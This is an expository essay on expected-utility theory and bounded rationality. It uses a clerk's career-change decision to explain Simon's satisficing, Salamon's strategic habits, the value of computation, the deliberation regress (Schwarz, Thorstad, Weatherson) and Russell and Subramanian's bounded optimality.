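# Strategic Agency and Expected-Utility Maximisation for Bounded Agents

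## What do "strategic", "agent-like" and "maximising expected utility" mean?

Expected-utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. An agent following it weights the value of each possible result by its probability, adds these up for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total. People and machines can hardly ever carry out this calculation in full. People mostly rely on habit and rules of thumb, and occasionally make a plan. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have all asked how much planning and how much calculation serves such limited agents well, but they often use the same words in different senses.

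Choosing a career shows most of the difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* opens with a similar example, in which a biology degree may lead to a well-paid job or to unemployment and heavy debt. Suppose Ruth, an office clerk who wants to retrain, is considering an electrician's apprenticeship and a short course in web design.

### Expected utility

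To apply the theory, Ruth needs a utility for each outcome, which is a number for how much she prefers it to the others, and a probability that the outcome will follow if she picks the option. Suppose she settles on these:

| Option | If it goes well | If it goes badly |
|---|---|---|
| Apprenticeship | Steady work: probability 0.8, utility 7 | She drops out: probability 0.2, utility 1 |
| Web-design course | Work she loves: probability 0.4, utility 10 | Back to the office: probability 0.6, utility 2 |

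The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For an option $A$ with possible outcomes $o$:

$$EU(A)=\sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

The apprenticeship has an expected utility of 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.8, and the course has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2. According to the theory, Ruth should therefore become an electrician, even though the outcome she would like most could come only from the course.

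The sizes of the gaps between utilities matter, as well as their order. If going back to the office were worth 4 to Ruth instead of 2, she would rank the four outcomes the same way, but the course would score 6.4 and become her best option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the usual method for measuring these gaps, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. Ruth compares steady work for certain with a gamble between the best outcome (work she loves) and the worst (dropping out). If she finds the two equally attractive when the gamble gives her a two-thirds chance of the best outcome, then steady work is two thirds of the way up her scale, which is 7 on a scale from 1 to 10.

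Most theorists take her probabilities to be her own degrees of confidence, though one could also use objective chances, or whatever confidence the evidence warrants. If they are her own degrees of confidence, the theory requires only that her beliefs, preferences and choices fit together, and does not assess whether 0.8 was a sensible number to start from.

"Maximising expected utility" has a second, looser sense. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences meet certain consistency conditions, then some set of utilities exists for which she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. Decision theorists say that such a person "can be represented as" maximising expected utility. This describes a pattern in her preferences, and she need not do the calculations that the stricter sense requires. People arguing about whether people "really" maximise often switch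 between the two senses.

### What the theory takes for granted

The textbook chooser has advantages that Ruth lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* lists complete information about the options, perfect foresight of the consequences of each, and the means to solve the resulting optimisation problem, however large.

Ruth knows of two kinds of training out of perhaps several hundred, so the best option may not be in her table. Her probabilities are also unreliable. The college may publish completion rates, but those mostly describe school-leavers, and she is forty with a mortgage. *Decision Theory* makes the same point about a mountaineer who has good weather statistics for the region but must still judge how far to trust them and whether they apply to the day of the climb.

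Expected-utility theory also makes no allowance for the cost of thinking, a problem raised in 1967 by the statistician Leonard Savage, one of the theory's founders. To comply fully with the theory, a person asked to bet money on a remote digit of π would have to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize, because the digit follows logically from things the person already knows. Savage wondered whether the theory could account for this cost, and suspected but could not prove that the attempt would lead to paradox.

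The economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), had already argued that real choosers cannot meet these "severe demands". In chess, a game with fixed rules and no hidden information, he reckoned that a sequence of sixteen moves, eight by each player, allows about 10²⁴ legal continuations, far more than any player examines. He found no evidence that people perform, or could perform, the computations the classical theory requires in any choice of real complexity. He admitted that his own evidence was mostly common experience, but the chess figure does not depend on psychological evidence.

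Simon set the new task of describing a kind of rational behaviour "compatible with the access to information and the computational capacities" that real organisms have in the surroundings where they live. A *bounded agent*, in this sense, is a person or machine with limited time, memory, information and computing power. Simon treated these limits as part of the problem the agent has to solve. An animal's top speed restricts what it can do, and so does the amount it can work out before it has to move. He wrote that some of what we call the environment may lie inside the organism's own skin.

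### What strategic people do

A bounded agent can still go about things well or badly. Anna Salamon took up this side of the matter in *Humans are not automatically strategic* (2010), a post on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI. She was replying to another member's story of a would-be comedian who sets out to become the best in the world and, to that end, watches re-runs of a Garfield cartoon. People do have goals of a kind, she wrote. They tell stories about them, pick activities that seem to suit them, and feel glad or disappointed at the result. But there are eight things they do not do automatically:

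- (a) ask what they are trying to achieve;
- (b) ask how they would know if they had achieved it, and how to track progress;
- (c) become really curious about anything that would help;
- (d) go and find it out, for instance by asking how others reached the same goal, or by counting which of their own methods have worked;
- (e) test many different approaches, unfamiliar ones included, and keep track of the results;
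- (f) put most of their remaining effort into whatever works best;
- (g) make sure that the goal is one they truly want, and settle doubts in advance so that these stop draining their energy;
- (h) use surroundings and company to keep themselves going through frustration and temptation.

One of Salamon's examples, which could apply to Ruth, is that many people go through long training "to make money" without first spending a few hours comparing salaries. If Ruth spent an afternoon reading salary tables and phoning a few working electricians, she would take care of much of (d) and might change both probabilities in her table.

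*Strategic behaviour* here means choosing goals deliberately, looking for good ways to reach them, acting on what one finds, and checking whether it works. Expected-utility theory takes Ruth's preferences as given, but strategic behaviour also includes questioning them, as in item (g), where she asks whether she wants to leave the office at all or only wants a different manager.

Salamon explains the failures by arguing that most possible courses of action are ineffective, just as most possible answers to a calculus question are wrong, and that neither evolution nor culture has pushed people hard enough towards the few that work. This is plausible, but it rests on analogy and everyday observation. She didn't measure how common the failures are or how much harm they do, so her list is best read as a description of strategic behaviour. Whether people who follow it do better would have to be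 tested.

### Agents, and degrees of agency

In *The Power of Agency* (2011), posted on the same forum, Luke Muehlhauser argued that few people are very "agenty" if an agent is anything whose choices "maximize the fulfillment of explicit desires, given explicit beliefs". Someone guiding a piece of chocolate to their mouth fits this definition well enough. Over days or weeks, however, Muehlhauser argued that the same person's actions come from a jumble of evolved mechanisms, many of them poorly suited to modern life.

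Muehlhauser's definition is demanding. *Decision Theory* defines an agent simply as an entity, usually a person, that is capable of deliberation and action, and Ruth meets that definition even on her worst day. Muehlhauser's also requires maximising, so it would exclude a woman who knows exactly what she wants, has well-founded beliefs about how to get it, and stops at the first option that is good enough, which seems wrong. The part of his idea that comes in degrees is more useful. A system is more or less *agent-like* according to how far goals, a model of the world and plans organise its behaviour over time.

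LessWrong's reference entry on agency proposes, as a test, that the more agentic a being is, the better one can predict its actions from its goals. The entry contrasts agency with "sphexishness", which is running a stored routine whether or not it does any good. However, one may be able to predict the outcome without being able to predict the actions that lead to it. A friend who knows that Ruth is highly strategic and wants steady work can predict that she will probably get it, but may not be able to predict how, because Ruth will have found out things that the friend doesn't know.

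In AI, the word "agent" is used even more loosely. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no accepted definition, and noted that OpenAI stresses systems that accomplish tasks independently, while Anthropic stresses language models that direct their own processes and use of tools. Lassiter and Bent grade systems on five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence (staying consistent in memory, context and intent). Because a system can score high on one dimension and low on another, *Active Inference* (2026) objects to ranking AI systems by a single "level" of autonomy. For example, a program that repeats one fixed routine for a month without supervision is very autonomous but hardly goal-directed.

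### Three things that strategy is not

In game theory, a strategy is a course of action open to a player, often a complete plan for every situation that could arise. Game theorists study how each player's best choice depends on what the others do. Ruth has no opponent, but she can still be strategic in Salamon's sense, which doesn't require anticipating anyone's moves.

Being strategic is also different from being intelligent. Salamon knew that the glass floor of a tall building would hold her and that exercise furthered her goals, but knowing these things did not automatically change what she felt motivated to do. She guessed that perhaps 5% of people could see the use of her eight habits once someone pointed them out, and she thought that even for them, seeing the use of the habits was a long way from practising them. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) similarly proposes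 grading an AI system's agency separately from its intelligence, by how rigidly the system keeps its preferences, how far it proceeds without human oversight, and how persistently it pursues a goal when its first approach fails.

Expected-utility maximisation is harder than agency to distinguish from strategy, because descriptions of the ideal agent so often include both. Simon's paper has an example of strategy without expected-utility maximisation. A man selling his house decides that $15,000 is an acceptable price and, since offers arrive one at a time, takes the first that reaches it. He has a goal, a way of pursuing it and a clear test of success, but he has not assigned a probability to anything. He would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but he may never have both offers at once. He could calculate what price to accept, and Simon discusses how one might set it rationally, but he would still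 be behaving strategically if he simply asked what the neighbours got for their houses.

Ruth could do something similar. Simon describes first picking out a set of satisfactory outcomes, and then looking for an option whose possible outcomes all fall within that set. If no such option exists, she has to lower her standard for what is satisfactory or keep looking.

The reverse case is a website that lists training courses. For each visitor, it estimates the chance that they will enrol on each course, multiplies that by the commission, and puts the highest-scoring course at the top of the page. This applies the expected-utility formula to one page view at a time, with money in place of utility. The site does not plan for the visitor's next visit or check whether Ruth ever finds work. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) describes a warehouse system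 that works out a simple plan of several steps, such as reorganising a section as stock levels change, as showing basic goal-directed behaviour "beyond mere optimization". The course website makes no such plan, so it would fall short of that description.

### Standards and procedures

Expected-utility theory can still be useful to Ruth even if nobody can carry out the full calculation, because it is more than a set of instructions. It can serve as a *standard* for which choices are good, as distinct from a *procedure*, the method someone actually uses to reach them.

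Moral philosophers developed the distinction to defend utilitarianism, in its classic form the view that an act is right if it brings about the most good overall. Critics objected that nobody could apply this test. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that they had confused an account of what makes acts right with a method for making decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* gives two parallels. The laws of physics govern a golf ball's flight, but golfers do not calculate forces before they swing. Investments are judged by total return, yet the best procedure for most savers may be to buy an index fund and leave it alone.

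The right procedure also depends on who has to use it. *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of arithmetic. The axioms that define correct addition are the same for a child and an adult, but a good course in addition would be different for each, and neither course would teach the axioms.

Some critics find this too convenient and ask what the standard is for if people should mostly ignore it when they decide. The usual answer is that it helps people choose between decision procedures and improve them over time. Ruth can ask whether people who spend a weekend on research before retraining end up better off than people who go with their first idea, without calculating an expected utility for either group in advance. This is a good answer, but it assumes that somebody can tell which procedures score well, which takes evidence.

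One unlucky result is poor evidence that a decision procedure is bad. Suppose Ruth picks the apprenticeship, hurts her back in the second year and drops out. She still chose well by the standard of expected utility, given what she knew. It takes the results of many choices, or of many people using the same procedure, to show that the procedure is bad.

Whether someone like Ruth benefits from becoming more strategic depends on whether the gains outweigh the hours she spends planning and the chances she misses in the meantime. The answer may differ between people and AI agents, and between kinds of task. Ruth also has to decide how far to trust the small difference between 5.8 and 5.2, because both numbers are *estimated values*, which differ from the true values by some error. If her real chance of finishing the apprenticeship is 0.7 instead of 0.8, its expected utility falls to 5.2 and the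 two options tie. Anyone who builds a system that only predicts or recommends, with no goals of its own in the world, faces the same problem.

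## Should an agent stop to calculate before it acts?

Ruth needed only a few multiplications to reach 5.8 and 5.2, but drawing up the table took her most of an evening, and going through salary figures would take another afternoon. Whether she should spend the time is itself a question for decision theory. In a 2017 blog post, *Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz found that the theory seems to give an odd answer, which is that an agent should never calculate if doing so has any disutility at all.

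### Schwarz's argument

The argument starts from the idea that the agent could have taken whichever option the calculation picks out without calculating first. Schwarz makes this precise with an agent at a fork in the road. She can go Left, go Right, or Calculate, which means working out the expected utilities of Left and Right and then taking the better one. How well each road turns out depends on whether the world is Bright or Dark.

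1. Each outcome is a little worse if the agent reaches it by calculating, because calculating takes time or effort. It is otherwise the same.
2. Whether the calculation ends in Left or in Right is probabilistically independent of whether the world is Bright or Dark. The calculation draws only on the agent's own probabilities and utilities, which are the same in either world.
3. So the expected utility of Calculate is a weighted average of the expected utilities of Left and Right, less the cost.
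4. An average of two numbers is never higher than the larger of them, so Left or Right (or both) must beat Calculate.

If the cost is a fixed amount $k$, and $C_L$ and $C_R$ stand for the calculation ending in Left and in Right, step 3 becomes:

$$EU(\text{Calculate})=P(C_L)\,EU(\text{Left})+P(C_R)\,EU(\text{Right})-k$$

Schwarz sets the same puzzle as an exercise in a textbook, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, and points out that the theory is a standard and not a procedure. An agent can therefore often meet it with little effort, for instance by habit, as most people do when they brush their teeth. But this doesn't explain why anyone should ever calculate.

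Schwarz is not convinced that we can avoid the problem by taking Calculate off the list of options that includes Left and Right. On this proposal, Calculate is a way of reaching a decision, and its alternatives are other ways, such as trusting one's instincts. But if an agent must choose a process before she can choose a road, she presumably needs a process for choosing that process, and so on for ever. Real agents stop somewhere, and if they can stop at one level, Schwarz asks why they can't stop at the level before and simply go Left. Someone standing at a fork also seems able to go left, go right, or sit down and calculate.

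Schwarz's other, deeper reply is that the result of the calculation, like Savage's digit of π, follows from things the agent already knows, namely her own probabilities and utilities. By the rules of probability, she must therefore already be certain which option has the highest expected utility, and it would be foolish to give up anything for a result she already has. The argument is correct about such an agent, but people who wonder whether to calculate don't know the result, and the independence premise fails for them.

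For example, suppose Ruth has filled in her table but not yet done the sums. At a glance, she thinks one option will come out at 5.8 and the other at 5.2, but she doesn't know which is which. If she picks one now, she expects 5.5. If she does the sums, she will choose the option that scores 5.8, so she expects 5.7 after subtracting 0.1 for calculating. Under the independence premise, she would have to expect only 5.4 from calculating, because the premise assumes that the answer "apprenticeship" has no bearing on whether the apprenticeship is the better option. But the answer does matter here, because Ruth is uncertain which option is better and the sums would settle that.

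This solution requires Ruth to entertain a mathematical impossibility, since 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 1 can't equal 5.2. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, explicitly allow this. Their decision-maker chooses among algorithms, and she may assign probabilities to "impossible" states, such as one in which a prime number is not prime. In their main example, she can win $1,000 by saying correctly whether a given number is prime, lose $1,000 by getting it wrong, or take $1 for passing. Most people without a computer would pass on anything but an easy number, and Halpern and Pass can represent this as a sensible choice. Schwarz points out that an agent with such beliefs is incoherent by the usual rules, and that it is no longer obvious that maximising expected utility is the right standard for her. Researchers who include the burden of thinking in the utility calculation mostly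 assume that it is.

### What a computation is worth

*Value of computation* is the expected improvement in a decision from further thinking, minus what the thinking costs. The AI researcher Eric Horvitz introduced the notion in 1987, as Halpern and Pass note, and Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave it a formal definition in the early 1990s. The idea adapts an older measure from decision analysis, the value of information. As *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) explains the difference, the older measure puts a price on a fact from outside, and the newer one on a fact the agent produces by thinking. For a single computation $c$, after which the agent acts at once, one can write it as:

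$$VOC(c,b)=\mathbb{E}_{b'}\!\left[\max_a EU(a\mid b')\right]-\max_a EU(a\mid b)-\text{cost}(c)$$

Here $b$ stands for the agent's present beliefs and $b'$ for her beliefs after the computation. She can't yet foresee $b'$, so she estimates how good her best option will look then, on average. From this she subtracts how good her best option looks now and any utility she loses by thinking.

Suppose a chess program can play a safe move, A, worth 10 for certain, or a sacrifice, B, worth 20 if it works and 4 if it doesn't. B is equally likely to work or fail. Nothing about the position is hidden, so searching further would show whether B works.

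- If the program moves now, it should play B, which is worth ½ × 20 + ½ × 4 = 12.
- If it searches first, half the time it will find that B works and get 20, and half the time it will find that B fails and play A for 10. On average that makes 15.

The search improves the decision by 3, so it is worthwhile only if searching reduces utility by less than 3. The whole gain comes from cases where the search changes the program's choice. If A were worth 3, B would be the better move whatever the search found, so searching would have no value even though the program would be just as uncertain about B.

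The gain from searching shrinks quickly as the search becomes less reliable. If the search gives the right answer 75% of the time, the gain falls from 3 to 1. At 62.5% accuracy the gain is zero, because B still looks as good as A even after an unfavourable report.

Russell and Wefald's full definition also allows for further thinking after the first computation. According to *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021), the agent counts the improvement from performing the computation "and continuing optimally", and she acts once no computation has positive value. *Learning to select computations* (2017) subtracts the disutility of the whole sequence of computations, which seems right, since the agent will have to carry out the later steps too.

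In general nobody can compute this full version, so researchers often use the one-step version above, which they call myopic. The myopic version can make an agent act without calculating when it should calculate first. Suppose the chess program has only quick checks that are right 60% of the time. One check can't change its move, so the myopic value is at most zero and the program runs no checks. But two independent checks would change its move if both came out against B, and the pair has a gain of about 0.28. The program should run both if they take little enough time.

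The harm done by stopping to think often depends on how urgent the matter is. In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, a reissued paper from the 1980s, Horvitz (2013) describes an automated system watching a patient in intensive care. The system must estimate the probability of a dangerous condition before deciding on a costly treatment. Its estimate gets more precise the longer it computes, but the patient is "gasping for breath" in the meantime. Horvitz multiplies the value of the answer at each moment by a factor that shrinks with delay. The product rises to a peak and then falls, and the system should stop computing at the peak even though more time would give a better estimate.

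If the patient's oxygen level starts to drop, delay reduces the value of an answer faster, and a cruder method that makes quick early progress becomes better than the more thorough one. A stored rule that needs almost no computation may also be worth having for emergencies. Horvitz drew these curves by hand to show how the quantities relate, and did not measure them on patients.

Halpern and Pass extend the idea to information that only makes thinking easier. In their example, a safe holds a secret worth $1,000,000, and its combination is 40 binary digits long. The first 20 digits reveal nothing about the secret, so by the ordinary measure they seem worthless. But they cut the combinations left to try from about a trillion to about a million, and anyone who could try those fast enough would pay well for the digits.

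The same accounting may explain some behaviour that looks like mere inertia. When Harvard offered its professors new health-care options, those already in a plan took up the new ones much less often than newcomers did. Someone fairly content with her plan has little to gain from studying the alternatives, while a newcomer has to study some of the options to choose one. Halpern and Pass show that a rational agent who takes the effort of studying the options into account could behave like this, but not that the professors were such agents. The economists who reported the pattern proposed several other explanations.

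### Type II rationality and the regress

In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good called the ideal behind these calculations "Type II" rationality. He defined it as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs" (quoted in Russell and Subramanian, *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*). His "Type I" rationality is ordinary expected-utility maximisation.

Chess was one of Good's examples. Russell and Subramanian estimate that a chess program that followed the type I ideal exactly would find the right move but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. A type II program has a time limit for each move. Of all the searches it could finish within the limit, it runs the one that leads to the best move. That search is hard to find, because to know which lines of play are worth examining, the program would have to know a good deal about what it would find there, and working that out may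 take longer than examining them. Russell and Subramanian conclude that choosing what to think about is often harder than the original problem.

Deciding how long to think also takes thought, which uses resources of its own. Weatherson's book chapter *Ties* (2024) uses a notation for this from the economist John Conlisk. Let P be the original decision problem, and let F be the operation that turns a problem into one that also accounts for the resources used in solving it. An agent who takes her thinking time into account faces F(P). But solving F(P) takes resources too, so she faces F(F(P)), and so on without end.

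Conlisk proposed ignoring the problems beyond the first few because they become too convoluted to matter. Weatherson objects that a convoluted problem can still have serious consequences. He adds that F(F(P)) may be harder than P, so there is no obvious reason to think a rational agent solves it and then stops.

In practice, engineers cut the series short. Horvitz admits in a footnote that designers must limit the effort a system spends on thinking about its thinking, and that they will have to find the limits by experiment or rule of thumb. Crude limits can work well, and chess programs have long benefited from simple policies about how far to look ahead. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* reports that planners using the myopic value do better than planners that don't reason about their computations at all. Halpern and Pass concede in *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) that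 the probabilities an agent needs in order to choose an algorithm may themselves take a lot of computation. Philosophers have wanted to know why it is rational to stop after one step, which none of this explains.

### Thorstad's two paradoxes

Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, discusses the regress alongside a puzzle he calls the problem of rational irrationality. A woman who needs a hotel room for a conference decides to take the first one she finds that costs less than $150, lies within five miles, has at least three stars and serves continental breakfast. This is a sensible rule, but it leads her to pass over an excellent room at $100 because it is six miles away, and end up in a barely acceptable one near the top of her price range. If someone pointed this out, she would probably want to change her booking. She seems to have acted irrationally even though she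 decided rationally. The economist Frank Knight accepted this outright in 1921, writing that when deliberation is more trouble than it is worth, "the rational thing to do is to be irrational".

Herbert Simon and most theorists after him avoid the paradox by judging an action rational if the thinking that led to it was rational. If it was rational to choose in this way, then it was rational to book the room. Thorstad calls this the way of indirection. His main objection is that it forces the same verdict on the thinking and its result, even when they deserve different ones. He supports this with a well-known test question in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people say the ball costs 10 cents, though the right answer is 5.

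In experiments, people take longer over this question than over a version without the trap and feel less sure of their answer, so they seem to be watching for mistakes. They also tend to get it right when the numbers make the wrong answer less tempting. Checking every quick answer would take too much time and effort, and any reasonable policy on when to check will miss some errors. Thorstad would therefore like to call their policy rational and their answer irrational, but the way of indirection rules that out.

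Other philosophers lower the standard, so that an action is right if it is good enough. Thorstad calls this the way of weakening. It would excuse the hotel booking, but it would also excuse a woman who sells her house for a satisfactory price when she could have got more without extra delay or risk. Thorstad thinks she has turned down free money. He also doesn't see how lower standards help with the regress, since someone still has to decide what counts as good enough, and people often think hard about that.

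Thorstad proposes judging each level separately by asking what would be best at that level. The booking was irrational because the six-mile room would have been better, but the method was rational because choosing by a short list of requirements was better than any more laborious method. The time and effort of searching count against a method of searching but not against a room. This extends the distinction between a standard and a procedure to thinking itself, and to thinking about thinking. Knight's remark is then not a contradiction, because "rational" and "irrational" apply to different things. Thorstad adds that philosophers should attend at least as much to how people decide as to what they end up doing. He gives the example of a mother who borrows too much because more urgent worries take up her attention. She chose badly but in a reasonable way, and someone deciding whether she deserves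 help ought to know both.

But the verdicts on actions can be very strict. Weatherson describes a man buying chickpeas who takes the nearest undamaged can. Some other can surely has a very slightly lower chance of being bad, so by a maximising standard the man has almost certainly acted irrationally. Weatherson finds this absurd and holds that the man may take any can he likes. Thorstad could reply that rationality comes in degrees and that the man's choice was very nearly the best, but the choice would still count as slightly irrational. Z Quanbeck similarly argues in Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, a discussion of Thorstad's later book, that such a demanding standard makes it harder to defend the apparently biased ways in which people inquire.

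### Does separating the levels stop the regress?

The regress threatens an agent in two ways, and Thorstad deals better with one than with the other. The first is that if the rational choice at each level depended on the solution at the next, there might be no rational choice. Some theorists have tried to prove that the series of problems has a joint solution. Thorstad cites a result by the economist Philippe Mongin in which a solution exists only if the agent's deliberation always produces the same action, whatever the state of the world, and such an agent would be ignoring her evidence. Separation makes these proofs unnecessary, because whether to book a given room and how to search for rooms are both well-defined questions with their own answers. The same is true of questions many levels up, where the best answer may be not to deliberate.

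But an agent may have no means of answering even a well-defined question, and she has to stop thinking at some point. Thorstad replies that people face only the first few levels, because they have no real options at the higher ones. Even at the level where they choose how to think, they mostly go by feeling. They carry on if an answer seems right and check it if it seems slightly off.

In a later blog post, *Inquiry under bounds*, Thorstad adds a condition that makes this reply somewhat harder to defend. A rational act must be right, and the agent must do it in response to the reasons that make it right. The reason for ending a hotel search is that searching further isn't worth the time and effort. If responding to that reason means working out whether the search is worth continuing, the agent must again compute the value of a computation, and the regress restarts. If it is enough that her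 feeling of having looked long enough tends to come at the right time, the regress stops. Thorstad's account of feelings suggests that he would accept this weaker reading, and I can see no other that a limited agent could satisfy.

Weatherson reaches a similar conclusion more directly. A rational agent has to follow the procedure that solves F(P), but she doesn't have to compute that it does, because any creature that follows rules must follow some of them without consulting a further rule. Schwarz asks why one shouldn't stop a level earlier, at P, and Weatherson answers with a bet. Someone offers a prize for announcing correctly whether a long logical formula is true in every case, and a computer will give the answer for a small fee. An agent with unlimited computing power would just announce the answer. A person who tried to do the same would be guessing, and should pay the fee instead.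 Theorists already excuse agents' ignorance of facts by judging them on expected rather than actual results, and Weatherson sees no reason not to excuse their limits on computation too.

Both philosophers describe what a well-adjusted agent does, but neither explains how she can tell whether she is one. Her sense of when to stop deliberating may have developed on small purchases and serve her badly when she chooses a career. To find out, she has to think about it, and she again faces the question of how long to think. The regress therefore now arises in maintaining habits instead of in each decision, and it does much less harm there. Weatherson discusses the economist Miles Kimball's suggestion that a shopper might spend one afternoon deciding how carefully to compare prices in future. If that takes four hours and she makes five hundred shopping trips, it adds about half a minute to each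 trip.

A machine's designer can do this work before the machine faces any decision. Russell and Subramanian recommend looking for the best program a given machine can run, a standard they call bounded optimality, instead of the best deliberation for each choice. Ruth has no designer and will not retrain five hundred times, but she can ask people who have changed careers how long they spent deciding and whether the last few weeks of deliberation changed their minds.

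## By what standard is a limited agent deciding well?

Suppose Ruth asks around and hears that people who were happy with a career change had mostly spent about a week deciding. She could copy them, but she might still wonder what makes a week better than a day or a month. She can't expect to maximise expected utility except by luck. AI researchers, psychologists and philosophers have proposed other standards that take her limits into account, but disagree about how much of expected-utility theory to keep.

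### The best program a machine can run

Russell and Subramanian judge the program that produces an agent's actions, and not the actions one by one. Their agent is a machine $M$, with a fixed speed and memory, running a program $l$. The set $\mathcal{L}_M$ contains every program the machine can run, and $\mathbf{E}$ contains the environments it may face, each with a probability $p(E)$. The value $V(l,M,E)$ is the utility of everything that happens when the machine runs the program in environment $E$. A *bounded-optimal* agent runs the program with the highest average value, weighting each environment by its probability:

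$$l_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}\;\sum_{E}p(E)\,V(l,M,E)$$

A perfectly rational agent also maximises this average, but over every possible way of responding to what it observes, including ways no machine could compute in time. In tournament chess, no program can always find the best move before its time runs out, but some program that fits on a given computer has the best expected score, so the standard of bounded optimality can always be met.

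A program must handle every case the agent meets, so the best one may still choose badly in some of them. Good's "type II" rationality requires the best deliberation in each decision. Russell and Subramanian note that the two standards coincide only if the designer builds the agent for a single decision in a single situation.

One of their examples fits Ruth if we change its seconds to days. Suppose both kinds of training will stop taking applications at the same moment, which could come at any time in the next ten days. Ruth will hear when it comes and can still apply then, using the best advice she has so far. She can get advice in three ways, and the quality of the advice is the expected gain from acting on it. Asking a friend takes 2 days and has quality 0.2, reading salary tables takes 5 days and has quality 0.5, and visiting workplaces takes 7 days and has quality 0.7.

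| Ruth's program | Value |
|---|---|
| Friend only | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| Tables only | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Visits only | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| Friend, then tables | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Friend, then visits | 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.21 |

Visiting workplaces gives the best advice, but she would probably run out of time. If she knew the closing date, she would need only the best method she could finish by then. Russell and Subramanian prove this, and also that a single method is enough when each day of delay makes the outcome worse by the same amount. A sequence of methods can be better than any single one only if the deadline is uncertain.

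Russell and Subramanian's larger example is an automated mail sorter. It scans the postcode on a letter, and a neural network has to pick a bin before the next letter arrives, at a random time. A correctly sorted letter scores 1, a missorted one scores 0, and the machine can send a letter to a reject bin. Slower networks are more accurate. In a simulation, they gave the machine 40 networks, taking from 1 to 40 seconds, and used an algorithm to find the best sequence in which to run them. Running a sequence lets the machine use a quick network's answer if the next letter arrives before a slower network finishes.

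The machine did best at about six letters a minute, where the sequence outperformed the best single network by about 7% on the same hardware. When the letters came more irregularly, the sequence did almost as well and its lead grew. The networks' accuracy followed an assumed curve, so the 7% is not a forecast for a real sorting office.

The designer doesn't need to know exactly how good each network is. If each is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible for its running time, and the designer's estimates of quality are off by at most $\epsilon_q$, the resulting program falls short of the best by at most $\epsilon+2\epsilon_q$. With errors of 0.05 and 0.02, the loss is at most 0.09. This works because the machine can only run ready-made networks in a fixed order. Russell and Subramanian expect the best program to be hard to find once designers can choose from a wider range of programs.

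### Good programs for faster machines

They therefore define a looser standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. A program $l$ meets it if there is some number $k$ such that, once environments are complex enough, $l$ on a machine $k$ times as fast does at least as well as any other program $l'$ does on the original machine:

$$\exists k,n_0\;\;\forall l',\,n>n_0:\quad V^*(l,kM,n,\mathbf{E})\;\geq\;V^*(l',M,n,\mathbf{E})$$

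Here $V^*$ is the program's value in the worst environment of complexity $n$. A program that meets the definition has a basically sound design, since it needs only a fixed increase in speed to match any rival. A badly designed program may fall further behind as problems grow, however much its owner spends on hardware. Computer scientists judge ordinary algorithms similarly, by how fast their running time grows. The guarantee is of little use if $k$ is enormous, and it doesn't show how well the program will do on the present machine.

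Russell and Subramanian also show how to build a program that meets this standard whatever the deadline turns out to be. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1, then the best for 2, for 4, for 8 and so on, and keeps the best answer so far. Ruth would do nothing for a deadline of one day, ask her friend for two, ask again for four, and visit workplaces for eight. If she could work four times as fast, she would finish all of this in 2.75 days. By then, following "friend, then tables" at normal speed would have given her only the friend's advice. A fourfold increase in speed is always enough to make up for the extra work if each component program is the best for its deadline.

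Ruth can't upgrade her brain the way a machine's owner can often buy a faster processor. She also has no designer to specify the environments in which her method should be judged. She could judge it by how well it serves forty-year-old office clerks, everyone who retrains, or herself across all the decisions she will ever make. The best method may be different for each, and the definition doesn't determine which of these standards to use.

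### Paying to depart from a default

*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) builds an agent's limits into the quantity it is modelled as maximising. The agent doesn't itself subtract a penalty for thinking from utility, because that would give it a new function to maximise and start the regress again. It tries to maximise utility until its resources run out at a moment it can't foresee, then acts on what it has worked out. To an observer, it looks as if the agent was trading utility against effort.

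The agent begins with a default distribution $Q$, which gives the probability of its choosing each option without further thought. Deliberation changes these probabilities to $P$. The best $P$ maximises expected utility minus a charge for moving away from $Q$:

$$F[P]=\sum_x P(x)\,U(x)-\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The second sum measures how far $P$ is from $Q$, and it is zero if the agent keeps to its default. The number $\alpha$ stands for the agent's resources, so that a larger $\alpha$ makes it cheaper to depart from the default. The solution is:

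$$P(x)=\frac{Q(x)\,e^{\alpha U(x)}}{\sum_{x'}Q(x')\,e^{\alpha U(x')}}$$

Suppose Ruth has always liked the idea of designing websites, and would choose the course with probability 0.8 if she had to answer at once. With her earlier figures of 5.8 for the apprenticeship and 5.2 for the course, the formula gives:

| Resources ($\alpha$) | Chance of choosing the apprenticeship |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
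| 1 | 31% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 99% |

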